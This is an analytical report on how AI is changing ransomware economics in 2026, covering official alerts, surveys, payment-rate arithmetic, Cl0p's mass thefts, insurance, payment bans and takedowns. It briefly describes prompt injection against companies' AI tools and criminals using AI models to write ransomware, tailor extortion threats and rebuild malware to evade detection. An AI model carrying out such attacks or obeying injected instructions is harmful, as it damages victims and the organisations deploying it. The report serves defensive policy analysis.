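The best recent laboratory evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for practising attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have solved the hardest range the institute has built. The institute had not planted a flaw in it for them to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December 2026, and used stronger language in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

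This shows that AI can carry out a difficult attack from start to finish, but it doesn't give a value for s on real companies' networks. One range can't represent the variety of those networks, and the cheap open models that many criminals use may be less capable than the two that solved the range.

AI-assisted attackers have broken into organisations. The FBI's November alert describes an open-source framework, built for authorised security testing, that criminals had been using since at least August. In one campaign they took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers, though the alert doesn't say that those sign-ins worked. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie,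 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions. It also reports that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. These cases don't show that AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that AI tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". On this account, AI mostly lets criminals try known methods faster, more often and on more networks.

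More attempts can produce more break-ins even when the success rate, s, falls. Suppose a crew tries ten networks a month and breaks into two, so that s is 0.2. With AI it tries 100, many of them poor prospects, and breaks into ten, so s halves to 0.1 but the crew has five times as many victims. The crew will accept the lower rate if each extra attempt costs very little.

AI could raise s more directly by finding previously unknown flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were discovering far more vulnerabilities, but that as of 3 November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be true, because attackers can exploit old weaknesses more often without using the newly discovered ones.

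### More attackers

Anthropic's August 2025 report also described a criminal who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. The company judged that this person could not have built the core parts of the program without AI. This is good evidence that AI allowed someone with little skill to become a ransomware supplier.

There is less evidence about how many more people can carry out attacks with AI. Ransomware-as-a-service had already let affiliates attack without writing code, but they still had to get into a network, move around it and find something worth holding to ransom. Many more people could carry out ransomware attacks if AI did that work for them.

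In November the FBI warned that a cyberattack framework lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to JC Post. By early that month researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet, and the FBI thought the true number of installations was much higher. The original developer had withdrawn the code in October, but copies and a paid version were still circulating.

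For comparison, LockBit had 194 affiliates before its takedown. But the 1,600 panels are a poor measure of how many new criminals there are, because some probably belong to legitimate testers or researchers, one person can run several, and experienced attackers use such tools too.

Counts of ransomware groups don't measure how many new criminals have entered either, because a new brand may consist entirely of experienced ones. Researchers would need to track people rather than brands. Seized affiliate records made this possible for LockBit, and would do so again if police obtained them from groups active in late 2026.

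New attackers don't necessarily make money, and most of LockBit's affiliates apparently never did. An inexperienced attacker with an AI agent may break in but then fail to persuade anyone to pay. Such attacks would increase the harm but add little to criminals' income.

### More pressure per victim

An extortionist who reads the stolen files can find the most damaging ones and work out what the victim can afford. LockBit's affiliates rarely took the time to do this, but AI could read the files for them. In the New York University experiment, the models had to pick out sensitive files and write a ransom note that referred to them.

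The criminal in Anthropic's extortion case did this with an AI agent, which analysed victims' financial records to decide how much to demand and wrote threats tailored to each organisation. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but victims may not have paid them. The threats raise p or R only if victims respond to them.

Other forms of pressure have become common without any clear link to AI. The security company Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers had threatened employees' relatives or friends at 37% of the organisations. At 23%, respondents reported swatting, in which someone makes a false emergency call to send police to a person's home. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* adds that 57% of respondents had received threatening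 texts, letters or packages, and that 19% of victims reported a physical intrusion. AI can help find a relative's name and address, but people have long been able to do that by hand, and physical intrusions still require a person.

The payment rates reported by Coveware fell to record lows in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that AI has not made extortion generally more persuasive. Nobody knows what the rates would have been without AI, so it may still have slowed the fall. The mean payment jumped in the same quarter, but mainly because of Silent Ransom, a group that relies on phone calls and visits.

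### The rise in incidents since September 2026

Several official sources reported more AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026. The NCSC dated its "marked rise" from September. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of a broad shift towards "largely automated" attacks, with campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the bureau wrote "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence because an executive order required it to. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. These agencies see many incidents that never become public, so their agreement carries weight, although terms like "marked"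 and "numerous" can't be converted into a rate of attacks.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers all unauthorised access, not only ransomware. It can also overstate the number of attacks, because a single break-in at a shared supplier may require each of its customers to file a report.

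The widest comparison is a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, reported in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported large increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%.

| Firm | October 2026 compared with a year earlier, unless stated |
|---|---|
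| Sygnia | Attacks tripled |
| Cisco | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up about two thirds on October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%; severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Flat, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Flat |

Incidents very probably rose, because Reuters surveyed different kinds of firm in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan, and a change in one firm's client list can't explain the whole pattern. But the figures cover all breaches and don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Firms also had more calls from worried clients after a run of well-publicised hacks. GuidePoint's fivefold increase was in calls from regular customers, not in confirmed attacks.

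Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, said that lower-level intrusions were spiking while severe incidents stayed level, and he was wary of the idea that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders. If that held elsewhere, AI would be producing many more break-ins that defenders catch early or that lead nowhere, and extortionists earn nothing from those. But Sophos spent more hours on incidents even though its number of incidents stayed flat, which suggests that its cases were becoming harder to resolve. Two firms are too few to settle the question.

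One story in the survey suggests that the remaining shortage of labour may be in negotiating with victims. Guy Segal, Sygnia's chief executive, said that when an American company decided to pay the ransomware gang that had broken into it, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. The gang evidently had more paying victims than people to deal with them. This is a single anecdote from a firm that sells incident response, but it fits the laboratory evidence, in which AI handled the work on the victim's machine and the researchers left out negotiation. A gang that is short of negotiators gains little from cheaper break-ins until it can automate the bargaining too.

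### How AI came to be "linked" to 84% of attacks

In October 2026 an exclusive report from CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gave the most striking figure on how common AI has become in ransomware. It comes from the same Semperis survey as the figures on threats to families. THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) breaks it into two parts:

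- 40% of respondents reported an attack based on AI.
- 44% reported that attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI agents or systems.

"Linked" therefore covers two different things, and only the 40% bears on attackers' use of AI. The larger part doesn't require the attackers to have used AI. A company that lets an AI assistant read incoming email, for example, gives criminals something new to manipulate. The FBI's December warning describes how hidden instructions in outside documents can trick an internal tool into doing something it shouldn't. This danger could raise s for companies that adopt AI carelessly, but it doesn't make attacks cheaper or easier for newcomers.

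The headline also presents a share of victims as a share of attacks. CBS News wrote more carefully in its opening sentence that AI featured in attacks experienced by 84% of surveyed victims, but Semperis refers to 84% "of attacks". The difference matters because 69% of respondents had suffered several attacks within a year. If ten organisations each suffer three attacks and eight of them notice AI in one of the three, 80% of the victims have experienced an AI-linked attack, but only eight of the 30 attacks (27%) involved AI.

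Even the 40% figure reflects what victims believed. An organisation can see how quickly an intruder moved or how well written an email was, but seldom what software the attacker used. The same problem affects a Proofpoint survey that Palmer (2026) describes in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*. Those victims could not compare the attack they experienced with the same attack carried out without AI.

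The Semperis sample included only organisations where ransomware had disrupted business. THE Journal notes that this was a change from earlier years, so the survey can't show a trend. Semperis sells identity security and recovery products, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious. The polling firm Censuswide carried out the survey in the first half of 2026, before the rise that the NCSC and the FBI described. The survey is reasonable evidence that many victims think they have encountered AI in an attack, but it doesn't establish that AI made those attacks possible, cheaper or more successful.

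### Phone calls and impersonation

Incident responders saw a more familiar kind of crime during the same months. In the second quarter of 2026, phishing and other forms of deception became the most common way into the networks of Coveware's clients. Groups specialising in data theft, which accounted for a significant share of its cases, phoned employees in large numbers. Attackers also posed as staff to help desks and abused password resets. Once inside, they mostly worked by hand with ordinary administration tools.

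The Sophos survey is consistent with this. The root cause was malicious email in 26% of ransomware attacks and phishing in 24%. The share caused by exploited vulnerabilities, the leading cause for the previous three years, fell by 14 percentage points to 18%. If AI had already made it much easier to break into networks through software flaws, that share should have risen, unless attacks that rely on deception grew even faster.

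AI may have contributed to the deception, since a language model can write a convincing email in the victim's language and software can imitate a voice. Neither Coveware nor Sophos measured how often attackers used such tools, so these figures don't show how much AI contributed. They do show that extortionists in the spring of 2026 still relied heavily on deceiving people, a method that worked before AI.

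These findings predate the autumn surge, so they don't contradict it. Coveware's owner, Veeam, was among the firms whose caseload rose by about two thirds in October. Fourth-quarter data on how attackers got in will be a better test. If automated intrusion has become important to extortionists and not only to other hackers, a larger share of cases should begin with exposed systems and a smaller share with a phone call.

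### What defenders have gained

Defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Martin reports that Horne said AI let people find and fix flaws "faster than ever".

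Patch counts measure effort rather than break-ins prevented. A fix protects an organisation only once someone installs it, and the sudden discovery of a flaw can be disruptive. Claims Journal reports that European governments took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in the programming language PHP. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now wants IT teams to install patches within hours. Small firms without security staff will find this difficult.

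Evidence from inside organisations is mixed. In the Semperis survey, 49% of respondents said they had used AI successfully to detect or respond to attacks, while 23% said their AI tools had failed. The survey may understate the benefit of AI because every organisation in the sample had suffered a disruptive attack, which excludes firms that used AI to stop every attack before it caused disruption.

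Defenders may gain most by responding faster. The FBI advises organisations to isolate infected machines and revoke stolen passwords automatically, and to have staff review the decision afterwards, because an automated intruder can outpace a human team. Insurers could test how well this works by comparing how many intrusions ended in extortion among policyholders that automated these steps and among similar ones that did not.

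## Whether refusing payment still works when attacks are cheap

If automation cut the base case's cost per attempt from $2,000 to $200 and changed nothing else, attackers would still break in on one attempt in five, 15% of victims would still pay, and laundering and seizures would still take a quarter of each ransom. The saving matters most for attacks on poorer victims.

| | Would pay $400,000 | Would pay $20,000 |
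|---|---|---|
| Expected profit if an attempt costs $2,000 | $7,000 | −$1,550 |
| Expected profit if it costs $200 | $8,800 | $250 |
| Break-even payment rate at $2,000 | about 3% | about 67% |
| Break-even payment rate at $200 | about 0.3% | about 7% |

The saving adds only about a quarter to the profit from attacking the larger victim, which was already high, but it turns a loss on the smaller victim into a gain. The smallest ransom that covers the cost of an attack falls from about $89,000 to $8,900, so many organisations that were too poor to be worth attacking become targets.

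Refusing to pay still limits which victims are worth attacking. At a payment rate of 5%, an attempt on the smaller victim would lose the attacker $50 on average, and the smallest ransom worth pursuing would rise to about $27,000. But to fully offset cheaper attacks, the payment rate has to fall in proportion to their cost. After a tenfold fall in cost, the rate would have to drop from 15% to 1.5% to keep the smallest ransom worth pursuing at $89,000.

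A $200 attempt is still hypothetical. Buying access costs $439 on average, even after a fall in price that Flashpoint attributes to automated tools, so a group with $200 to spend would have to find its own way in. It would also need AI to do most of the work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes that half of attempts on small and medium-sized firms fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and the rest take ten. The average is 4.25 days, which would cost about $510 at the $30,000 salary the study assumes for a Russian specialist, and $200 would pay for less than two days.

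Cheap attacks on small victims would increase harm more than criminals' income. Suppose a crew can now make 100 attempts a month but finds only 30 large victims, so it also attacks 70 small ones. It expects a profit of $264,000 from the large victims and $17,500 from the small ones, which means small victims suffer 70% of the attacks but supply 6% of the profit. A payment rate low enough to make small victims unprofitable would barely reduce the crew's income, but it would spare most of its victims.

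### Cl0p's mass thefts

The Cl0p group's mass thefts since 2021 are a partial test of this question. For each one, the group buys an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, steals files from as many of the software's users as it can before anyone notices, and then extorts each victim separately. It doesn't encrypt anything, and it often never enters the victim's own network. Coveware has estimated how many victims paid in the earlier campaigns, and the last column below is the product of its figures.

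| Software and year | Organisations affected | Share who paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None among Coveware's cases | Unknown |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | No figure | Among the lowest, no figure | Unknown |

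The exploit for the Accellion campaign reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000, an exploit costs $3,000 per victim if it reaches 100 organisations, but only $120 if it reaches 2,500. One ransom of $400,000 would cover that price, even after the cost of laundering. A campaign the size of MOVEit could recover the price of its exploit if one of its 2,500 victims paid, although sorting the files and contacting victims would add to the cost.

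Coveware's figures for MOVEit don't clearly support its claim that the economics of these thefts weaken with each campaign. The payment rate was an eighth of the rate for GoAnywhere, the previous campaign, but MOVEit had so many more victims that roughly twice as many paid. Unless the average ransom fell by more than half, Cl0p earned more from MOVEit.

The Cleo and Oracle campaigns are better evidence that refusal works, because attacking many victims no longer made up for how few of them paid. However, Coveware sees only its own clients. If it handled 20 Cleo victims and 2.5% of all Cleo victims paid, it would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no payments.

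The kind of data stolen explains part of the decline. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, so they didn't need to ask the criminals. The files stolen through Cleo were not very sensitive. Neither explanation fits the Oracle campaign, in which the files were often commercially sensitive and victims generally couldn't work out what had been taken. Coveware thinks many victims would have paid under those conditions in 2021, but in 2025 few even replied.

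Coveware attributes this to companies and their lawyers learning how little paying achieves. Paying doesn't remove the legal duty to report a breach or make lawsuits much less likely, and the criminals may keep the data and demand more money later. Contacting them can also invite harassment such as swatting. Coveware advises clients against paying, so it has an interest in promoting this explanation, but the Oracle case is hard to explain without some change in victims' attitudes.

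Black Kite's *Ransomware Payments* also concludes that the Oracle campaign's technical method still worked while payments weakened. It adds little independent support because it relies on incident responders' reports rather than its own measurements of payments.

Poor results have not stopped the campaigns. Cl0p returned in 2026 with the thefts from Windchill users, and groups that copied its approach, such as ShinyHunters, have continued even though few of their victims pay. Coveware's explanation is that theft without encryption is cheap enough for criminals to tolerate a low success rate. This fits the break-even calculation, in which a 2.5% payment rate would ruin a group that spends $2,000 on each attempt against mid-sized firms, but not one that spends $120 per victim after it has the files.

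AI could also lower the price of the exploit. Veeam (2026) treats Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws and can write exploits for them, as a sign that many more flaws will surface. With a payment rate of 2.5% and a mean ransom of $400,000, a campaign built on a $300,000 exploit needs 40 victims to break even on average. At $30,000 it needs four, so criminals could profitably attack software with only a few customers. Software makers can use the same models to fix flaws before criminals exploit them, so the number of possible campaigns will depend partly on which side finds the flaws first.

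### A cheap attack that did get paid

Cl0p's mass thefts aren't representative of all cheap attacks, because they leave victims' systems running, whereas Akira encrypts data as well as stealing it. In July and August 2025, Akira used a single vulnerability to attack a record number of organisations, most of them mid-sized. Coveware reports an above-average payment rate for cheap, high-volume attacks of this kind. Akira accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025, and the mean payment across all cases fell by 66% to $376,941.

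This is closer to what cheap automation would mean for a small firm. If 25% of small victims paid instead of 15%, an attempt costing $200 against a victim worth $20,000 would make an average profit of $550, more than twice the figure in the table. Coveware says smaller organisations can't afford large ransoms but are easier to disrupt, which would explain why more of them pay.

Payments in the first quarter of 2026 also came disproportionately from victims of groups that encrypt data, according to Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026). The difference varies from quarter to quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, about 25% of Coveware's clients who faced only data theft paid, compared with 20% of all its clients. The theft-only rate was 19% a quarter earlier and 15% by mid-2026.

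Coveware expects criminals to go back to encryption as theft earns them less. The evidence so far is mixed. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks in the latest Sophos survey, up from 50% a year before, but encryption and disruption became less common among Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026. If AI takes over the tedious work of moving through a network and finding the backups, encryption could take almost as little effort as theft, and the low payment rates for theft would be a poor guide to what happens next.

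### What experts expected AI to do to payments

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is a rare attempt to estimate AI's effect on the payment rate directly. Its researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They estimated how each part of an attack would change if criminals had AI that could solve a particular task from two standard hacking tests. They made their estimates separately, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then revised their numbers, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

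The scenario was a ransomware affiliate of about ten people attacking firms with 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group gets in through a flaw in an internet-connected system, steals files and encrypts the rest. The researchers assumed that, without AI, about ten such groups existed, each making 200 attempts a year. They put the chance of technical success at 6.4% and the chance of payment after that at 30%, with a mean payment of $550,000. At that success rate and mean payment, and with 25% lost to laundering and seizures, a group breaks even if 7.6% of technically successful attacks lead to payment when an attempt costs $2,000, or 0.8% when it costs $200. Firms of this size would therefore remain worth attacking at almost any payment rate seen so far.

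The human experts disagreed more about the payment step than about most others. Some thought AI could find more valuable data and write more persuasively, especially for criminals working in a foreign language. Others replied that payment depends on company policy, and that law enforcement's professional negotiators would be far better at bargaining than an AI. Many doubted that a hacking test could reveal anything about negotiation. Those sceptical that AI would raise ransoms pointed out that gangs already match their demands to what a firm can afford, and that asking for more may put a small firm out of business. But AI might help criminals extract more by devising crueller threats, for example against hospital patients.

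The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five security specialists to test whether they could produce estimates more cheaply. These simulated specialists were the clearest in agreeing that a victim's finances, backups, insurance and policies determine whether it pays. Affiliates already have serviceable ransom notes and pricing methods, so better technical skills would add little. An attacker can become much better at breaking in without making the victim less able to restore its files.

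| Simulated experts' most likely value | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves all the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking such firms | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that the first break-in succeeds | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |

The first column shows the researchers' own starting values. The plausible range for payment in the last column is 12% to 62%, so the estimates show no clear effect in either direction. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the last column is the more useful guide to the present.

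One model played all five characters, so their opinions were not independent, and the researchers suspect that they were too alike. Their probability estimates were still within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away, so the humans seem to have reached similar numbers for payment despite their disagreements. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower than the humans', so the study may understate how much the volume of attacks would grow.

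The simulated experts also expected AI to draw more attackers to small firms but hardly change the number who target large ones. That matches the base-case arithmetic, in which cheaper attempts mainly make poorer victims worth attacking. But the model leaves out any improvement in defences, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on its exact figures.

### Sorting stolen files

Cl0p's results suggest that bulk theft fails partly because most stolen files aren't damaging enough to make victims pay. A few victims in every campaign may hold files that are, and an AI that reads all the stolen data could identify them.

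In a hypothetical group of 2,500 victims, 50 hold such files, a quarter of those 50 would pay, and nobody else would. If the gang has time for 100 negotiations and picks victims at random, it will talk to about two of the 50 and can expect half a payment. If it sorts the files first, it can approach all 50 and expect 12 or 13 payments. Sorting gets the gang 25 times as much for the same negotiating time, even though no victim has become more willing to pay.

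Silent Ransom has collected large payments from law firms, which shows that the right files can still bring in money. Coveware by Veeam warns in a report that thieves may also go first to a victim's clients with a sample of the clients' data, so that the clients press the victim to pay. AI could pick out those clients and write to all of them.

Sorting stolen files can't make them sensitive, and it doesn't answer the main objection to paying, which is that nobody can prove the thieves have deleted their copies. The same report acknowledges that payment may reduce the risk of publication in the short or medium term, so a victim with a deadline, such as a pending court case or merger, could still find paying worthwhile. Defenders can also use AI to search their own records and establish what the thieves took. MOVEit victims who could establish this had less reason to negotiate.

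If AI brings in thousands of unknown extortionists, the payment rate could even fall, because victims will have less reason to trust any one of them. Negotiators can study the past pricing and behaviour of established gangs, but lone operators may exaggerate what they hold or be unable to deliver what they promise.

### Automated negotiation

Haggling takes time, which has so far protected some small victims. In the base case, an extorted victim worth $400,000 brings the gang an expected $45,000 after laundering, and one worth $20,000 brings $2,250. A negotiator would have to handle 20 of the smaller victims to earn as much as from one of the larger, so a busy one will leave small victims waiting or send them a take-it-or-leave-it price. An AI that could run hundreds of conversations at once would remove that queue.

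It is unclear whether using AI to negotiate with every victim would persuade more of them to pay. In the Dutch police data, victims who negotiated paid more often largely because those with good backups never replied. An AI that negotiated with everyone would therefore reach many victims who had no intention of paying. But a small firm without a professional negotiator would face a persistent, fluent AI alone, and no published field data yet show how often such firms pay.

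Automation could raise attackers' income even at the same payment rate if it could estimate the most each small victim can afford. If careful bargaining raised the ransom from $20,000 to $30,000, the profit on a $200 attempt would nearly double, from $250 to $475, and the break-even payment rate would fall from about 7% to 4%. So far, the low payment rates of 2026 are not evidence that AI has made victims more willing to pay.

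### Backups against cheaper attacks

Backups protect a firm as well as they did before, but when attacks are cheap they are less likely to make attacking it unprofitable. In the earlier example, a firm that loses $30,000 for each day of lost work would pay at most $15,000 if it made daily backups. That was far below the $89,000 an attacker needed, but it is above the $8,900 needed when attacks are cheap. To make an attack unprofitable again, the firm would have to back up twice a day, which lowers the most it would pay to $7,500.

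The Dutch payment rates lead to a similar result. If 11% of victims pay, as among those with fully recoverable backups, a $200 attack is profitable when the ransom would exceed about $12,000. When attacks cost $2,000, that threshold was $121,000. If 58% pay, as among those whose backups failed, the threshold for a $200 attack is only $2,300. Working backups are therefore still valuable, but they no longer keep attackers away from mid-sized firms. This agrees with the 2017 model by Laszka and colleagues, in which no realistic amount of backup effort deterred attackers whose costs were low.

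Attackers also can't usually see a firm's backups before they break in, so what they can respond to is the average payment rate among similar firms. A low rate deters them, but the rate for small firms may stay high. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites 2024 research by the company Beaming, in which only one in four British businesses consistently followed good backup practice and 34% kept a copy physically disconnected from the internet. A disconnected copy matters more against automated attackers, because software that can search a whole network for backups can't reach it.

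There is plenty of room to lower the payment rate, and doing so doesn't require outperforming AI. The rate among small firms would have to fall from 15% to just under 7% to make the $20,000 victim unprofitable. Better backups could plausibly achieve that for encryption, but they wouldn't help with stolen files, where the payment rate depends on how much victims trust a criminal's promise.

### Insurance when claims arrive together

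Insurers can pay for expensive accidents because accidents usually happen to different clients at different times. If claims are independent, an insurer with 10,000 policyholders, each with a 2% chance of a $300,000 claim in a year, can expect about 200 claims costing $60 million. Chance will rarely move that total by more than about $8 million. But if one flaw in shared software exposes 5% of its policyholders in the same month, the insurer faces another 500 claims, costing $150 million.

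Cheap automation makes such months more likely, because an attacker can use a new flaw against every exposed firm before most have installed the fix. Refusing to pay avoids only part of the insurer's losses, so a campaign that earns the attackers no profit could still cost insurers a great deal. Victims of a mass theft still need lawyers and investigators, and those whose systems are down lose revenue whether or not anyone pays the ransom.

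Insurers would probably react as they did to the losses of 2019 to 2021, with higher prices, narrower cover and stricter conditions. Stricter conditions would help if they reduced the chance of a break-in. Halving s in the base case would double the smallest ransom worth pursuing, from $8,900 to $17,800. Higher prices would hurt firms that gave up their cover and lost access to the insurer's specialists. Those specialists would also be scarce in a mass attack, because many clients would need them at once. Insurance helps victims refuse to pay partly by giving them time, but that time is less useful if no specialist is free to restore the network.

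Insured victims in the Dutch data paid about 2.8 times as much ransom as comparable uninsured ones, though insurance may not have been the cause. If it was, a small firm that would have paid $20,000 without insurance would pay $56,000 with it. An attack on the insured firm would still lose money on average at the old cost of $2,000, but at $200 the expected profit would be $1,060, about four times the profit from the uninsured firm. Low limits on ransom cover, with higher limits for recovery and lost income, therefore become more important as attacks get cheaper.

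### Bans and the firms outside them

A payment ban needs much better compliance when attacks are cheap. If each attack costs $2,000, a ban has to stop nearly 80% of payments to make attacking a $400,000 victim unprofitable. If each costs $200, it has to stop about 98%. A few hospitals or utilities that paid secretly, or under an exemption, could keep the whole group worth attacking.

A ban on payments also does less to steer attackers away from public bodies when attempts are cheap. A criminal who wastes $200 rather than $2,000 on a council that is banned from paying may not bother to check the next target first. AI might make that check almost free, in which case a careful gang could still skip public bodies. Under the British plan, gangs would find it harder to identify which infrastructure operators are covered, because the government won't publish a full list.

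Cheaper attacks also make the gap in the payment bans' coverage more serious, because they make small private firms practical to target. The bans in North Carolina and Florida and the British plan leave most of these firms free to pay.

In theory a ban would work best on these firms, because it would need to stop only a little over half of their payments to make attacks on a $20,000 victim unprofitable, compared with 98% for the larger one. But in Dey and Lahiri's model, if each payment leads to half an extra break-in, a ban on $20,000 ransoms is worthwhile only when refusing costs the victim less than $40,000. A firm with no usable backup could easily lose more than that, and might not survive. Small firms would need help with recovery before a ban on their payments could do more good than harm.

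## Whether tracing and takedowns still work when attackers multiply

Takedowns have worked best when many criminals depended on one group, as LockBit's 194 affiliates did. If attackers work alone with AI tools, an operation against one leaves the others untouched. Tracing scales poorly too, because a $20,000 ransom can take investigators as long to follow as a $400,000 one.

How much enforcement weakens depends on what lone attackers still need from other people. Many now need an AI model, and the companies that run the most capable models can refuse to serve them.

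### When an attacker no longer needs a group

Affiliates join a ransomware group to get its software, its extortion website and a name that victims recognise. AI can increasingly replace the software and the website. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a case called JadePuffer, in which one hacker used AI agents to write the code for the break-in, steal data and negotiate with the victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a French-speaking political activist broke into at least 14 of 42 target organisations and ran a leak site without help from a group.

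The trust that ransom payments depend on is harder to automate. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address in the JadePuffer ransom demand. The attacker had also encrypted the files in a way that made them unrecoverable. A victim who paid could have sent the money to an address nobody controlled and still lost the data.

Under the profit equation, a group that takes 20% of each ransom is worth its fee to an affiliate only if its trusted name raises the payment rate by at least a quarter. For example, if 15% of victims pay a known group, an affiliate would earn more alone as long as more than 12% still paid.

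| Attack on the $400,000 victim, at $200 per attempt | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|
| With a group that takes 20%, if 15% of victims pay | $7,000 |
| Alone, if 15% pay | $8,800 |
| Alone, if 5% pay | $2,800 |

If victims strongly distrust unknown attackers, affiliates will stay in groups and police will still have large targets. Otherwise, groups may dissolve and takedowns will reach fewer attackers. Coveware could help show how strong this distrust is by publishing a separate figure for how often victims pay lone operators. Distrust does little to help victims, who may lose their files whether or not they pay.

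Automation also makes it easier for other criminals to replace someone who is arrested. Vu and colleagues suggest that individual arrests may achieve little in a well-developed criminal market because they help competitors. Competitors gain less when attackers are short of time, since they may never get to an arrested affiliate's remaining targets. But if 100 automated attackers are all scanning for the same flaw, arresting one leaves every exposed firm open to the other 99.

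AI may also help attackers recover faster from losing their servers. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents tested whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Other automated steps registered web addresses and set up servers for phishing. Few criminals have a spy agency's resources, but much of this work is routine and AI can reproduce it. In the base case, a crew making ten attempts a month loses $70,000 if a takedown stops it for a month, but only about $2,300 if it can rebuild in a day.

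### What lone attackers still share

An attacker who works alone can still depend on other people's systems. Vu and colleagues argue that economies of scale push criminal markets towards shared infrastructure. Some booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, ran on larger booters' systems, so closing a large booter could also disable smaller ones that looked independent.

| Shared service | How a lone attacker might do without it |
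|---|---|
| Hosting companies | Use ordinary cloud accounts or the victims' own servers |
| Access brokers | Search automatically for exposed passwords and keys |
| Attack frameworks | Switch to a copy or a rival tool |
| Cash-out services | Open exchange accounts with false or stolen identities |
| AI companies | Use stolen accounts or open-weight models |

Anthropic's account of suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters shows how some of these substitutes work. One of them used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and keys that developers had left in it. The results went to a Telegram group as they were found. This operator didn't need an access broker, but did need Amazon and Telegram, which have legitimate businesses and can close accounts.

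Attack frameworks are a poor target for takedowns. Martin reports that the NCSC named Artex as the most prominent in November 2026 and listed five others, adding that "different tools come and go". The agency also said the tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Defenders can gain more by learning to recognise that noise than police can by removing one tool, although later versions may be quieter.

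Cash-out is harder to replace, because every attacker paid in bitcoin needs someone to exchange it. The five largest services handled 51% of traced ransomware money in 2025, and AI won't necessarily reduce that share. But automation can make it easier to open accounts at legitimate exchanges. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, get past their identity checks and save the verified accounts for later.

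Inexperienced attackers may also be easier to catch. The ShinyHunters affiliate with the app-searching system exposed a server address and several Telegram credentials. According to Axios, researchers often find AI-assisted attackers' exposed servers and the AI instructions left in their malware.

The risk of punishment matters more when attacks are cheap, because automation lowers c, the cost of an attempt, without necessarily lowering F, the expected cost of punishment per attempt. Suppose one attempt in 4,000 leads to a punishment that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid. F is then $250, which exceeds the $200 cost of the attempt and wipes out the profit from the $20,000 victim. Attackers in Russia may face almost no such risk, but AI could draw in people who live where police can arrest them.

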